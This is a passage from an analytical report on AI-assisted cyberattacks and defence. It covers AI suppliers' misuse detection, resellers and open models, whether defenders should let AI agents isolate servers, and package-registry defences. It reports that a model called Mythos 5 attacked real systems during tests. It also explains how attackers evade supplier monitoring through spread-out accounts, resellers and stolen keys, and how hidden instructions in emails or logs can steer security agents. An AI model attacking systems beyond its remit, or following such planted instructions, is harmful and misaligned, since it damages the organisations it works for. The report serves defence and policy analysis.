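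Guru and colleagues also found that the share of banned accounts they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The rating is Anthropic's own, and it measures how concerning the misuse was, not how many attacks succeeded.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, during the period covered by the September report, though it disclosed separately that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during tests. The finding is encouraging but limited, because a supplier can count only the misuse it detects. Strong safeguards may also send attackers to other models. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities by collecting its answers. Anthropic's safeguards made the attempt less effective, and Zhipu's employees switched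 to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they considered those less well protected.

### Open models, resold access and suppliers that do not look

When an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves, the model's developer can't see their requests and has no account to ban. If the attacker instead rents the model from a hosting company, that company could look for misuse but may have neither the staff nor the incentive. Martin reports that the NCSC largely attributes the low cost of the recent attacks to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

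A reseller buys or steals access to a commercial model and passes on requests from its own customers. The original supplier still receives the requests but can't easily tell who sent them. If a reseller spreads one attacker's 1,000 requests evenly over 500 accounts, each account carries only two of them, mixed with harmless requests from other people. A supplier that summarises activity account by account won't see the attack. Google's investigators found a China-linked group using tools that pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts in this way.

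Suppliers can still look for the reseller. Google recommends studying the network connections that resellers use, and Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts to ban them all together. But attackers can often replace banned accounts. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days. Google also found a group trying to use a script that opens premium accounts automatically.

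Attackers who use stolen API keys are harder to spot because the accounts belong to real customers. The French-speaking hacktivist rotated several keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. A Russian-speaking criminal group stole an AI company's keys and automatically switched to using them, so the company paid for the AI used in attacks on itself and others.

Resale can also let a supplier see requests from people who chose a different supplier. Anthropic discovered that the Chinese company Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model. Anthropic could read their requests, but the accounts belonged to Moonshot's network and did not identify the customers.

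Some suppliers do little to stop attackers, as ARTEX users have found. Forkast reports that attackers now choose AI services for their lack of guardrails. Its article describes an attack that the security company Unit 42 investigated, in which an agent using DeepSeek sampled about 100 systems from a list of 25,209, tested 40 and found three vulnerable ones within minutes.

Attackers can also divide their work between suppliers. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the people it banned increasingly seemed to be using several models, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats that they may switch models during an operation. An attacker could use a closely monitored model only for ordinary programming and an open one for the incriminating steps. Suppliers can connect some of this activity by sharing what they find, but they get no information from a model running on the attacker's own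 computer.

### Privacy and wrongly blocked defenders

To link requests over several weeks, a supplier has to keep them, and they can contain a lot of private information. While investigating Chinese companies that were copying Claude's abilities, Anthropic came across names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people who had used other firms' models. Many did not know that their requests had reached Anthropic or that its investigators might examine them.

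Broad searches also expose the work of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. The company had reason to be concerned about some of the others because they could have had dangerous uses.

Some business customers have agreements that the supplier won't keep their requests. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but the virology platform used such an agreement to hide its users' activity. A classifier could still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but investigators would have no earlier requests to compare it with. As a compromise, suppliers could keep records briefly and let people read them only after an automated system had flagged the account. The case for keeping records is stronger for agents that send commands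 to other people's computers than for private conversations.

Filters that mistake defenders for attackers can block legitimate security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals continue work that the company's filters might otherwise block. The program should help established testing companies most. Sinan Can Demir, the student who exposed the AISI agent's malware, had no such approval when he asked Claude to evaluate the code. A filter that blocked discussion of suspected malware might have prevented him from getting help.

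The three companies' reports don't include the number of defenders wrongly blocked, so it is hard to judge whether the filters are too strict. Blocking can also hinder defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can switch to an unfiltered model in minutes, while a defender may work for an employer that allows only one approved supplier.

Filters therefore seem most worthwhile for tasks that the supplier's model does much better than anything attackers can get elsewhere. Blocking a task that a free model does equally well mainly inconveniences honest users. Watching for such tasks may still lead investigators to an attacker who has not switched to a free model.

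### How many attacks pass through a supplier that could see them?

A supplier can process an attacker's requests without recognising the attack, as may happen at Anthropic when the attacker uses a resold Claude account. If the attacker runs a downloaded model instead, no supplier receives the requests. The NCSC names both resold accounts and downloaded models as causes of the recent rise but gives no figure for either.

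The suppliers' own reports can't be used to estimate what share of attackers they can see, because the reports include only misuse the suppliers could see. Evidence from attackers' computers avoids that problem. The FBI has such evidence from ARTEX installations, where DeepSeek's models were especially common. But DeepSeek both sells access to its models and lets people download them, so some of those attackers may have sent every request to a company that could have read it. The FBI's sample may also be unrepresentative.

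*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found another attack system, exploit_agent, because its operator had left the server exposed to the internet. The server held stolen data and tools for breaking into more accounts. If investigators routinely published which model each such system used, and whether the model ran locally, through a reseller or on the supplier's own service, they could start to estimate the share of attacks that suppliers can see. Suppliers probably see less of this activity than they did in 2025, because cheap open models have become good enough for many attacks.

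## Can defenders let AI act on what it finds?

Defenders can already let software take small, easily reversed actions by itself, such as ending a suspicious login session. In December 2026 the FBI urged them to automate basic containment too. Letting an AI agent disconnect an important server or rewrite a firewall's rules is much riskier, because a mistake can disrupt a company as badly as an attack. A senior NCSC official argues that, for this reason, AI currently helps attackers more than defenders.

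### Chismon's argument

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made this case in a September 2026 post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026). It opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems while "all defensive problems are political problems." "Political" here covers anything that needs other people's agreement. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) gives some of the post's examples, such as getting money to replace an old server or getting a firewall change approved when nobody is sure what it might break. A better AI model does not remove these obstacles.

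Martin reports the rest of the argument, which has four steps:

1. An attacker gets a clear signal of success. For example, an exploit either works or fails. Automated tools handle such signals well.
2. Defensive work often gives no such signal, so an automated system may not be able to tell whether its action worked.
3. A failed attack may simply achieve nothing, but a defender acts on live systems that the company needs. A bad patch can cut off staff who work remotely, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business.
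4. Because success is hard to measure and mistakes are costly, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Chismon concludes that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up.

### Isolate the server or wait?

Suppose an AI agent at the freight company warns at 2 a.m. that an intruder may control the server that prints delivery labels. The company can let the agent isolate the server immediately, or wait an hour for the manager on call to decide. Zorz quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, as saying that deciding to take a live system offline can take that long even when the alert arrives in seconds.

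The example partly supports Chismon's claim about signals. An intruder who tries a stolen password learns immediately whether it works. If the company isolates the server and nothing else happens, it may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one. Someone has to investigate to find out which. But other defensive tasks give a clear signal. A defender can try to log in with a revoked password, or repeat an attack that a new patch should block. Checking that these changes haven't broken anything else in the company is harder.

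The claim about harm is correct too, but waiting can also do harm. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, C the cost of isolating a healthy server, and L the extra damage an intruder would do during the wait. If the alert is real, the server will have to go offline either way, so that cost drops out of the comparison:

expected loss from isolating at once = (1 − p)C

expected loss from waiting = pL

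Isolating at once is therefore better when p is greater than C / (C + L). The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Cost of a needless isolation (C) | Extra damage from waiting (L) | Isolate at once if the chance of a real attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label server, one-hour wait | $20,000 | $300,000 | 6% |
| Label server, five-minute wait | $20,000 | $25,000 | 44% |
| Main booking system, one-hour wait | $400,000 | $300,000 | 57% |

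If the alert has a 20% chance of being real, isolating the label server costs $16,000 on average and waiting an hour costs $60,000, so the agent should act. At the same probability, isolating the booking system costs $320,000 on average and waiting still costs $60,000, so the agent should wait. A company that can get a decision from a person within five minutes has much less reason to automate.

Many alerts have less than a 20% chance of being a real attack. In a SOC where one alert in 10,000 is real, even AIDA, the accurate triage agent from Tsegai and colleagues' test, would escalate nearly 120 harmless alerts for each real one. At those odds, isolating the label server costs about $19,800 per alert, while waiting costs about $2,500. An agent can therefore be accurate enough to decide which alerts people should read but not to disconnect servers.

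Defenders need much less certainty to take cheaper actions. Suppose that ending an employee's login session wastes $20 of working time if the alert is false, and prevents only a tenth of the damage if it is real. Ending the session would still be worthwhile if just one alert in 1,500 were real.

Chismon's last step, about who answers for an action, explains why companies often wait when they shouldn't. The formula weighs every dollar of loss equally, but the manager on call may not. Chismon writes that to some board members, a defensive mistake that shuts down the company's computers would look much like an attack, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone." The manager will get the blame for disconnecting a healthy server, but can share it with the attacker if waiting lets an attack succeed.

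Someone has to answer for what an agent does, but that doesn't require them to approve each action as it happens. Banks let software decline suspicious card payments, and they answer to customers for its mistakes. The freight company's directors could likewise decide in advance that an agent may isolate the label server at night if an attack is likely enough, and take responsibility for that rule.

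### Five measures of risk

Chismon's post also gives defenders five measures for judging how risky it is to automate an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table explains each one plainly and applies them to three actions the freight company might automate.

| Measure | End one employee's login session | Isolate the label server | Change a firewall rule for the whole company |
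|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much the action affects | One person | One server and whatever depends on it | Every office and server |
| Impact: how much harm a mistake does | A minute's delay | Late deliveries | Could stop several services |
| Criticality: how important the affected systems are | Usually low | Moderate | High, since they include bookings and payroll |
| Predictability: how well staff can foresee the effects | High | Fairly high, if staff know what uses the server | Low |
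| Reversibility: how easily staff can undo it | The employee logs in again | Staff reconnect it, but some deliveries are already late | Easy, unless the new rule locks staff out of the firewall |

The company could reasonably automate the first action now, automate the second under agreed conditions, and leave the third to people. But similar-looking actions can score very differently. Ending a service account's session, for example, might stop every program that relies on it.

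The NCSC suggests starting with something more cautious than any of these actions. According to Heaton, it recommends first using tools that advise a person instead of changing systems themselves, on a limited set of systems where mistakes are easy to undo. Chismon's example is an AI that summarises threat reports for analysts.

All five measures describe the risk of acting, so a company still has to estimate the risk of doing nothing. A firewall change that scores badly on every measure may be the right choice if an intruder is copying the customer database. The measures are easier to apply to accidents than to sabotage. An attacker who learns that a company automatically isolates suspicious servers could make healthy ones look infected, so that the company shuts down its own business. Limiting how many machines an agent can isolate in an hour would reduce that danger but slow the response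 to a real, fast-spreading attack.

### What the FBI and CISA advise

US agencies have put more weight on the danger of waiting. On 5 December 2026, the FBI recommended that organisations automate core containment actions, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems. Staff would review the activity afterwards and decide what else to do. On 30 November, CISA had advised organisations to prepare and practise their response plans. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that it also urged them to authorise actions in advance.

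Advance authorisation answers part of Chismon's objection, because a named person can weigh the risks before an incident instead of at 2 a.m. during one. Advance authorisation also doesn't require AI. A fixed rule can revoke a password when the same account logs in from two continents within a minute, and staff can predict exactly what the rule will do. Chismon's doubts are about AI agents that choose among many possible actions, while the FBI recommends a few standard ones, so their advice conflicts less than it appears to.

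The FBI doesn't want organisations to automate everything. Its notice lists 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI tells organisations to check these addresses before blocking them, because cloud providers reassign addresses and a harmless service may now be using one.

The FBI also says that internal AI tools that read untrusted outside information, such as emails or invoices, must not be able to make payments, alter records or change system settings unless a person validates the action. Attackers can hide instructions in such material. This restriction complicates containment triggered automatically by an AI agent, because a triage agent reads logs that contain text written by the attacker, and isolating a server changes how the system is set up. If an organisation applied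 the restriction strictly, a person would have to approve each isolation.

Defenders can let the agent investigate but have a simpler program carry out a short list of permitted actions. If the agent's account has no permission to disconnect the booking system, hidden instructions can't make it do so. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, reports similar advice from the NCSC's interim guidance of August 2026, which says organisations should first decide how much freedom an agent needs and shouldn't rely on the safety features built into the model. An attacker could still trick the agent into using its permitted actions at the wrong time, which is a good reason to permit only actions that are easy to reverse.

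### The case for a defender's advantage

The NCSC had sounded more hopeful in spring 2026, when it published a post with AISI on how AI could bring "game-changing improvements" for defence. The post covered three uses: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. It also described how organisations could prepare to keep a "defender advantage" as AI improved.

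That advantage comes from controlling the network. Defenders can arrange their systems and place sensors as they choose, while an intruder has to work with whatever is there. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* quotes the NCSC as saying that defenders can "shape the battlefield". It adds that defenders can share what they learn openly worldwide, and that an intruder has to stay hidden every time, while a defender needs to detect the intruder only once. AI could increase these advantages by learning what is normal on a network and connecting small signs of intrusion from different machines.

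This is a good argument about well-run networks, but many companies don't know their own networks well, and an attacker's agent may find a forgotten server before the company remembers it exists. The claim about sharing also needs qualifying, because attackers share tools such as ARTEX. Defenders can share more openly, but companies are often reluctant to reveal a break-in. According to the summary in LLM Wiki, a wrong response, which is Chismon's third step, can also do more harm than the original attack.

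In an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Adkins, Evron and Schneier describe four overlapping developments that could benefit defenders. AI first helps researchers find flaws. Organisations then make that work a routine they can repeat at scale. Then software makers use AI to find and fix flaws before release. Finally, in what the essay calls the self-healing network, organisations use AI to patch the software they already run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the maker.

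There was already evidence for the beginning of this sequence. In August 2025 seven teams in a US government competition used AI systems to find 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time. Finding flaws suits AI because a test can confirm whether a flaw is real, which is the same reason Chismon gives about attacks. The self-healing network is a much bigger step. A company that patches another company's product may break it, and the essay's three authors acknowledge that it is unclear who would then be liable. They call all four developments speculation.

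RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, bases its optimism on history. In the 2000s, people worried that easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit would let anyone break into anything. Attackers adopted them, but defenders also used them to test their own systems. Tuncdogan expects the new AI tools to be most dangerous before defenders adapt. He thinks the advantage will then depend on what AI can't yet do, such as niche skills or the use of insiders.

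Defenders could gain a lot if he is right. Tuncdogan cites research by the think tank RAND, which found that attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker stayed usable for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately discovered the flaw. If software makers find such flaws first, attackers will lose some of their most valuable tools. An early version of Claude Mythos reportedly helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

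But the comparison with Metasploit is mostly about finding weaknesses, while Chismon's argument is mostly about acting on them. If a tool finds 271 flaws, each one needs to be repaired. Software makers have released patches at record rates since June 2026, and each customer still has to install them without breaking anything. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC was asking IT teams to patch within hours. That leaves less time to check whether a patch cuts off remote workers.

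### Britain's Cyber Shield

The NCSC is trying to solve the problem that Chismon describes. Its Cyber Shield project, which it is developing with Britain's technology ministry, would use AI agents to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks. The organisations that own the systems would control both kinds of agent.

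Pairing a defending (blue) agent with an attacking (red) one could give defenders some of the feedback they usually lack. After the blue agent closes a weakness, the red agent can try to exploit it again. A failed attempt is good evidence that the repair worked, but it doesn't show whether the repair broke something else, such as the payroll system.

The plan, which the agency published in July 2026, has six parts. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes them as:

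- agents reliable enough for owners to trust with significant changes in real time
- secure ways for agents in different organisations to cooperate
- automated discovery and repair of weaknesses
- sharing of findings between organisations, so that one can contain a threat another has seen
- scans of important British networks to measure the country's exposure
- rapid action on a national scale, such as blocking malicious web domains

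The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC gave no timetable and said some parts of the plan would need significant research progress. CPO Magazine expects detection to come first and automated responses to breaches much later.

National blocking would be risky because of its reach, even though staff could reverse it quickly. If an agent wrongly classified a parcel company's website as malicious, much of the country could lose access to it at once. Sharing findings carries a similar risk, because many organisations could repeat one organisation's mistake within seconds. A delay of a few minutes between the first organisation's response and everyone else's would give people a chance to notice the mistake, but it would also slow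 the wider response.

Security professionals who spoke to Computer Weekly mostly doubted whether organisations could use such a system. Michael Adjej of Illumio pointed to old equipment and slow patching, and Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would deal with everything that large-scale scanning found. Michael Jepson, who leads penetration testing at CybaVerse, said the organisations getting breached were mostly failing at basics such as passwords and monitoring. All three work for security companies, but their doubts are consistent with the NCSC's findings about recent attacks.

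### The present and the long run

Chismon says that defensive agents are not ready to be relied on today and that making their autonomous actions safe enough is an unsolved problem. He expects research to help, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it. Schneier and his co-authors describe a future that they say may not arrive, and Tuncdogan expects a dangerous transition before defenders catch up. All of these views could be right, since they concern different periods.

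Events since September fit Chismon's forecast that attacks would grow. Two months after making it, he co-wrote the NCSC post that reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The rise only weakly supports his explanation, because standard security practice would have stopped nearly all of those attacks, with or without defensive agents.

The disagreement about the long run is mainly over how much of his argument will still hold as AI improves. More accurate detectors would raise the chance that an alert is real, which would justify automatic isolation more often. Agents could also catch more mistakes by first testing changes on a copy of the network. Neither improvement determines who is responsible for the mistakes that remain, but companies can decide that themselves, and some could do so now. Heaton points out that a director needs only an afternoon to approve a time for patching.

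Access to the best models could matter too. Tuncdogan warns that Britain may come to depend on a few outside suppliers, whose prices, safety rules or export restrictions could limit what defenders can use. Defenders would also have to show those suppliers sensitive code and system plans, which is a reason to develop domestic and open-source alternatives. Even with equal access, organisations would adapt at different speeds. A software company may be able to test and install an AI-written patch in an hour, while a hospital with a ten-year-old scanner may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve any change.

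## Can defenders reduce how much they need to watch?

Defenders can reduce how much they need to watch by making fewer events dangerous. For example, if a company's servers block package versions less than three days old, nobody has to decide right away whether a new release is malicious. Most measures like this are simple rules that need no AI, and package registries switched several of them on by default in 2026. But each measure leaves some routes of attack open, and organisations have been slow to adopt the ones they have to set up themselves.

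### Waiting before installing

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the installer ignore versions younger than a set age. It works if someone finds and removes the malicious version before the wait ends. In several well-known attacks, the malicious versions were removed quickly, which suggests that even a short wait can help. PyPI's report on the March 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx gives the timelines for both, and Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) gives the timeline for axios.

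| Malicious release | Time until removal or quarantine | Would a three-day wait have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| axios, March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| event-stream, 2018 | About two months | No |

A one-day wait would have blocked the first four. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* puts the March LiteLLM exposure at only 46 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI carried out the quarantine. In the invented paper-dates attack, the freight company's server would have kept version 1.2.0 overnight. Staff would have removed version 1.2.1 from the registry days before it was old enough to install, so the SOC would have had no alert to handle.

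These packages have many users and many people watching them, so their detection times are probably shorter than average. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* (daniakash.pages.dev) estimates that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of 21 well-known incidents. Both samples are small and hand-picked. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, recommends waiting eight days, based on download figures and detection times from GitHub's database of security advisories. That database contains only malware that somebody eventually found.

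Waiting does not stop malware that has already gone unnoticed for months. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. The XZ backdoor went undetected for more than four weeks. An attacker who expects a three-day wait can write malware that stays inactive for a week, although scanners would then have a week to examine it.

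### Who installs first, and what happens to urgent fixes?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, a blog post against waiting periods, objects that they work only because other people install the new version and get hacked. The post has a point about fairness, and the March LiteLLM attack partly supports it, since PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users. But a security company can download and scan a package without becoming a victim, and scanners or outside researchers caught several of the attacks of 2026 this way. If everyone waited three days, scanners would still catch most crude malware, but malware that activates only on a real developer's computer would take longer to find.

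The post proposes that registries themselves hold every new release in a queue, as Debian does when it holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version. Such a queue would also protect a developer who runs one install command outside a carefully configured project. The registry could notify maintainers of each waiting release, which would alert them to any they hadn't made. npm's five-minute scan is already a very short queue. A longer one would need someone to decide which releases were urgent enough to skip it, and PyPI's staff have little time for that. The post suggests charging companies for faster review.

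Urgent security fixes are a more serious problem for waiting periods. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, exempts these fixes from the wait, and so does its competitor Renovate. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait if the version a project already uses has a known flaw. These exemptions work only if somebody has announced the flaw. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, an attacker's AI may work out from the changed code what was wrong and exploit it while companies are still waiting to install the fix.

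The risk of delaying updates is growing. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers long-hidden flaws. A company could reasonably wait three days before installing routine updates, but test and install announced fixes the same day. The 21-day wait that the security company Snyk imposes on its automatic upgrades would be harder to justify, at least for internet-facing software.

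Some tools for coding agents instead favor the newest releases. *YUL* (2026) describes one that stops agents from choosing outdated packages. It rejects an exact older version and often suggests a range that starts at the newest release. If a project also waits three days before installing new releases, following this suggestion might leave it with no version it can install. Changing YUL to compare against the newest version that is at least three days old would fix this.

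### Publishing from a verified build

Many attackers have published malware with a stolen password or token. Trusted publishing removes the need to store one. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and build process may publish a package. When that build runs, GitHub or another build service issues a signed, short-lived token that identifies the build, and the registry checks the token before accepting the release. A thief who copies the token has very little time to use it.

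Trusted publishing also gives defenders a warning sign. GitHub says that when a package suddenly stops using it, people investigate whether an attacker with stolen credentials released the new version. In the axios attack, the attackers published their version by hand, while the legitimate one had come from an automated build.

The check can confirm where a release came from, but not that its code is harmless. On 1 June 2026, attackers published more than 30 Red Hat packages containing the Miasma worm. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, they used a maintainer's account to add a fake release process to temporary branches, which are separate copies of the project's code. Nobody had touched the protected main branch, and every check passed. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported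 ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid records of origin. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes a similar case in September.

In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing. npm had identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. Suppose a developer called anna authorised the repository "anna/dates" to publish a package, then abandoned the account name. A stranger could claim the name, create a new "dates" repository and publish malware as the package's next version, without stealing anything.

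*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 packages were open to this attack. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) adds that the packages had over 10 million downloads in total and that GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem. Bloom also blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of these packages, which shows that the packages were in use but not that anyone had hijacked them.

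GitHub had already recognised the danger of recycled names. In 2026 it began adding permanent IDs to its build tokens, although existing repositories could choose whether to switch (BoostSecurity Labs, *Sleeper Squats*). After the October disclosure, npm also made new publishing permissions expire after 48 hours unless the project has successfully published with them (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*). The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) presents this as a way to limit hijacks through reclaimed names.

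Following GitHub's advice exposed these maintainers to the flaw. Trusted publishing is still safer than a password stored in a build system for years. But when thousands of projects rely on the same check, one mistake in it affects them all, so they also need a different kind of protection. A three-day wait, for example, would have given someone time to notice a hijacked release.

### Approved packages and blocked scripts

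An approved list lets developers and their coding agents install only packages the company has accepted. It stops most attacks that depend on a new or misleading name, including bait aimed at coding agents. It would also have stopped the eight packages Arghire describes, unless somebody had approved one. A poisoned update to an approved package still gets through if the list covers package names rather than specific versions.

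A list also greatly reduces how much defenders must screen. In the trials by Montaruli and colleagues, PyPI had about 58 times as many releases to check as the one company did.

Coding agents make approved lists more valuable but harder to maintain. In a contributed article based on Bloom's data, Adebayo reports that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's. Adebayo also reports two or three direct installations a day on developers' machines, or 60 to 90 a month, so 350 presumably describes unusually busy machines. Many of these packages will already be approved, but if staff take a week to approve each new one, developers will look for a way around the list.

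Blocking install-time scripts is less disruptive. npm has traditionally run any setup scripts in a package when a developer installs it, giving them the same access to files and passwords as the developer. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 2.2% of npm packages had such scripts. At that rate, a developer would need to consider about 22 packages in a typical project with 1,000. On PyPI, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found that 94.4% of the malicious packages it uncovered in three months attacked during installation. The share on npm may differ, but a rule that affects so much malware and so few honest packages is unusually worthwhile.

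Attackers can avoid the rule by putting malicious code in the package's main program. Microsoft (2026) describes a July attack on packages from AsyncAPI, a set of developer tools, in which the malware ran as soon as another program loaded the package, so blocking install scripts did not stop it. Attackers also still use install scripts. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes an attack that same month that used an ordinary install script despite npm's recent security changes. Developers who had not yet upgraded npm would still have run the script automatically.

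### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains from a successful break-in. Build systems need narrow permissions because they often hold credentials and also process code from strangers. In one common attack, someone submits a pull request, and the project's automated build runs the submitted code with access to the project's secrets. In June 2026, GitHub changed its build service, GitHub Actions, to refuse such code by default in the situations attackers most often exploit.

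Defenders can also reduce how much they need to watch by making credentials expire. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* says that new npm tokens with permission to publish now last at most 90 days. LiteLLM's leaked master key was a different kind of credential, but a 90-day limit would have disabled it by 25 August, more than six weeks before an attacker used it.

If LiteLLM had given its agents a token limited to pull requests on one repository, instead of the owner's token, the attacker could have proposed a malicious change but would have needed another way to get it released. The NCSC and its Five Eyes partners warn against giving agents excessively broad access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Narrow access limits the damage even when an agent follows hidden instructions.

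Narrow permissions make agents less useful. An agent that can't reach the test database can't find out why a test fails, and a developer in a hurry may give it full access, intending to restrict it later. Permissions that expire automatically are a decent compromise.

### The registry changes of 2026 and the attackers' response

GitHub described many of its changes in a July 2026 post. The table also includes a later GitHub change and some changes by other organisations.

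| Month in 2026 | Change | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| January | The Rust registry lets projects accept only trusted publishing | Publishing with a stolen token |
| February | npm adds an optional waiting period | Spreading a new malicious release |
| May | npm lets maintainers require a person's approval for each release | Publishing from a hijacked build |
| June | npm freezes important accounts for 72 hours after an email change or use of a recovery code | Taking over a maintainer's account |
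| June | GitHub announces that npm 12 will block install scripts by default | Running malware during installation |
| July | Dependabot waits three days by default | Spreading through automatic updates |
| October | GitHub previews lock files for build processes | Slipping altered tools into a build |

BoostSecurity Labs' *Pinning the Unpinnable* reports that the October preview had its own defect, which let code from a stranger's copy of a project pass as the original, and that GitHub fixed it on its servers within hours.

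The security company Intel 471 reviewed ten months of attacks up to June 2026 and expects such controls to make stolen tokens and install scripts less reliable for attackers. Intel 471 also found attackers already using other routes, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026). One group hid a task that ran when a developer opened the package's folder in a code editor. Another moved its malware into the step that compiles a package, and a third abused the trust between GitHub and npm to gain publishing rights.

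The attackers behind the node-ipc compromise avoided install scripts in May, a month before GitHub announced that npm 12 would block such scripts, which suggests that attackers were not simply reacting to the new rules. They may have been trying to evade scanners that inspect install scripts. Attackers have alternatives, so closing one route won't reduce attacks by as much as its past popularity implies.

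The alternatives can still be worse for the attacker. Malware that waits for a program to load it may run hours or days after installation, or never, which slows a worm down. Intel 471's *Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) also doubts that the public release of two worms' source code will cause a surge of copycats, because using the code well requires detailed knowledge of build systems and publishing. A capable AI model could supply some of that knowledge, so this barrier may not last.

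### Good practice and slow adoption

The NCSC claims that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and Martin reports its view that AI makes strong foundations more important than ever. The claim about prevention is plausible, but many organisations don't follow the advice.

Waiting periods provide some of the best evidence on this. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Ten months after GitHub introduced the optional wait, only 135 (9%) had turned it on, even though the setting takes just a few lines of text. None of those projects had dropped it completely by the end of the study, which suggests they were content with it. Of the 75 that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so after an automated checking tool warned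 them.

Few developers object to the measure, then, but most never get round to adopting it, which is a strong argument for making it the default. When GitHub made a three-day wait standard in July, it probably protected more projects in a day than the optional setting had in a year. But the default covers only updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer who installs a package by hand bypasses it. Tanaka and colleagues found a Dependabot configuration file in just 1,529 of 9,165 popular repositories, though some of the others may use a different tool.

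Loose version ranges also expose projects to malicious releases. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious March versions. It calls these packages unprotected, which is a little harsh, because a library that requires one exact version of a dependency is hard to combine with others. Developers of finished applications that use those libraries have less excuse for not pinning exact versions in a lock file. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version.

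Partial adoption also protects an organisation less now that AI agents can keep searching for whatever it missed. A company that has properly secured 99% of its 2,000 accounts still has 20 weak ones. Registries can protect millions of developers by changing a default, but nobody outside the company can secure those 20 accounts that way, and its own staff have to find them first.
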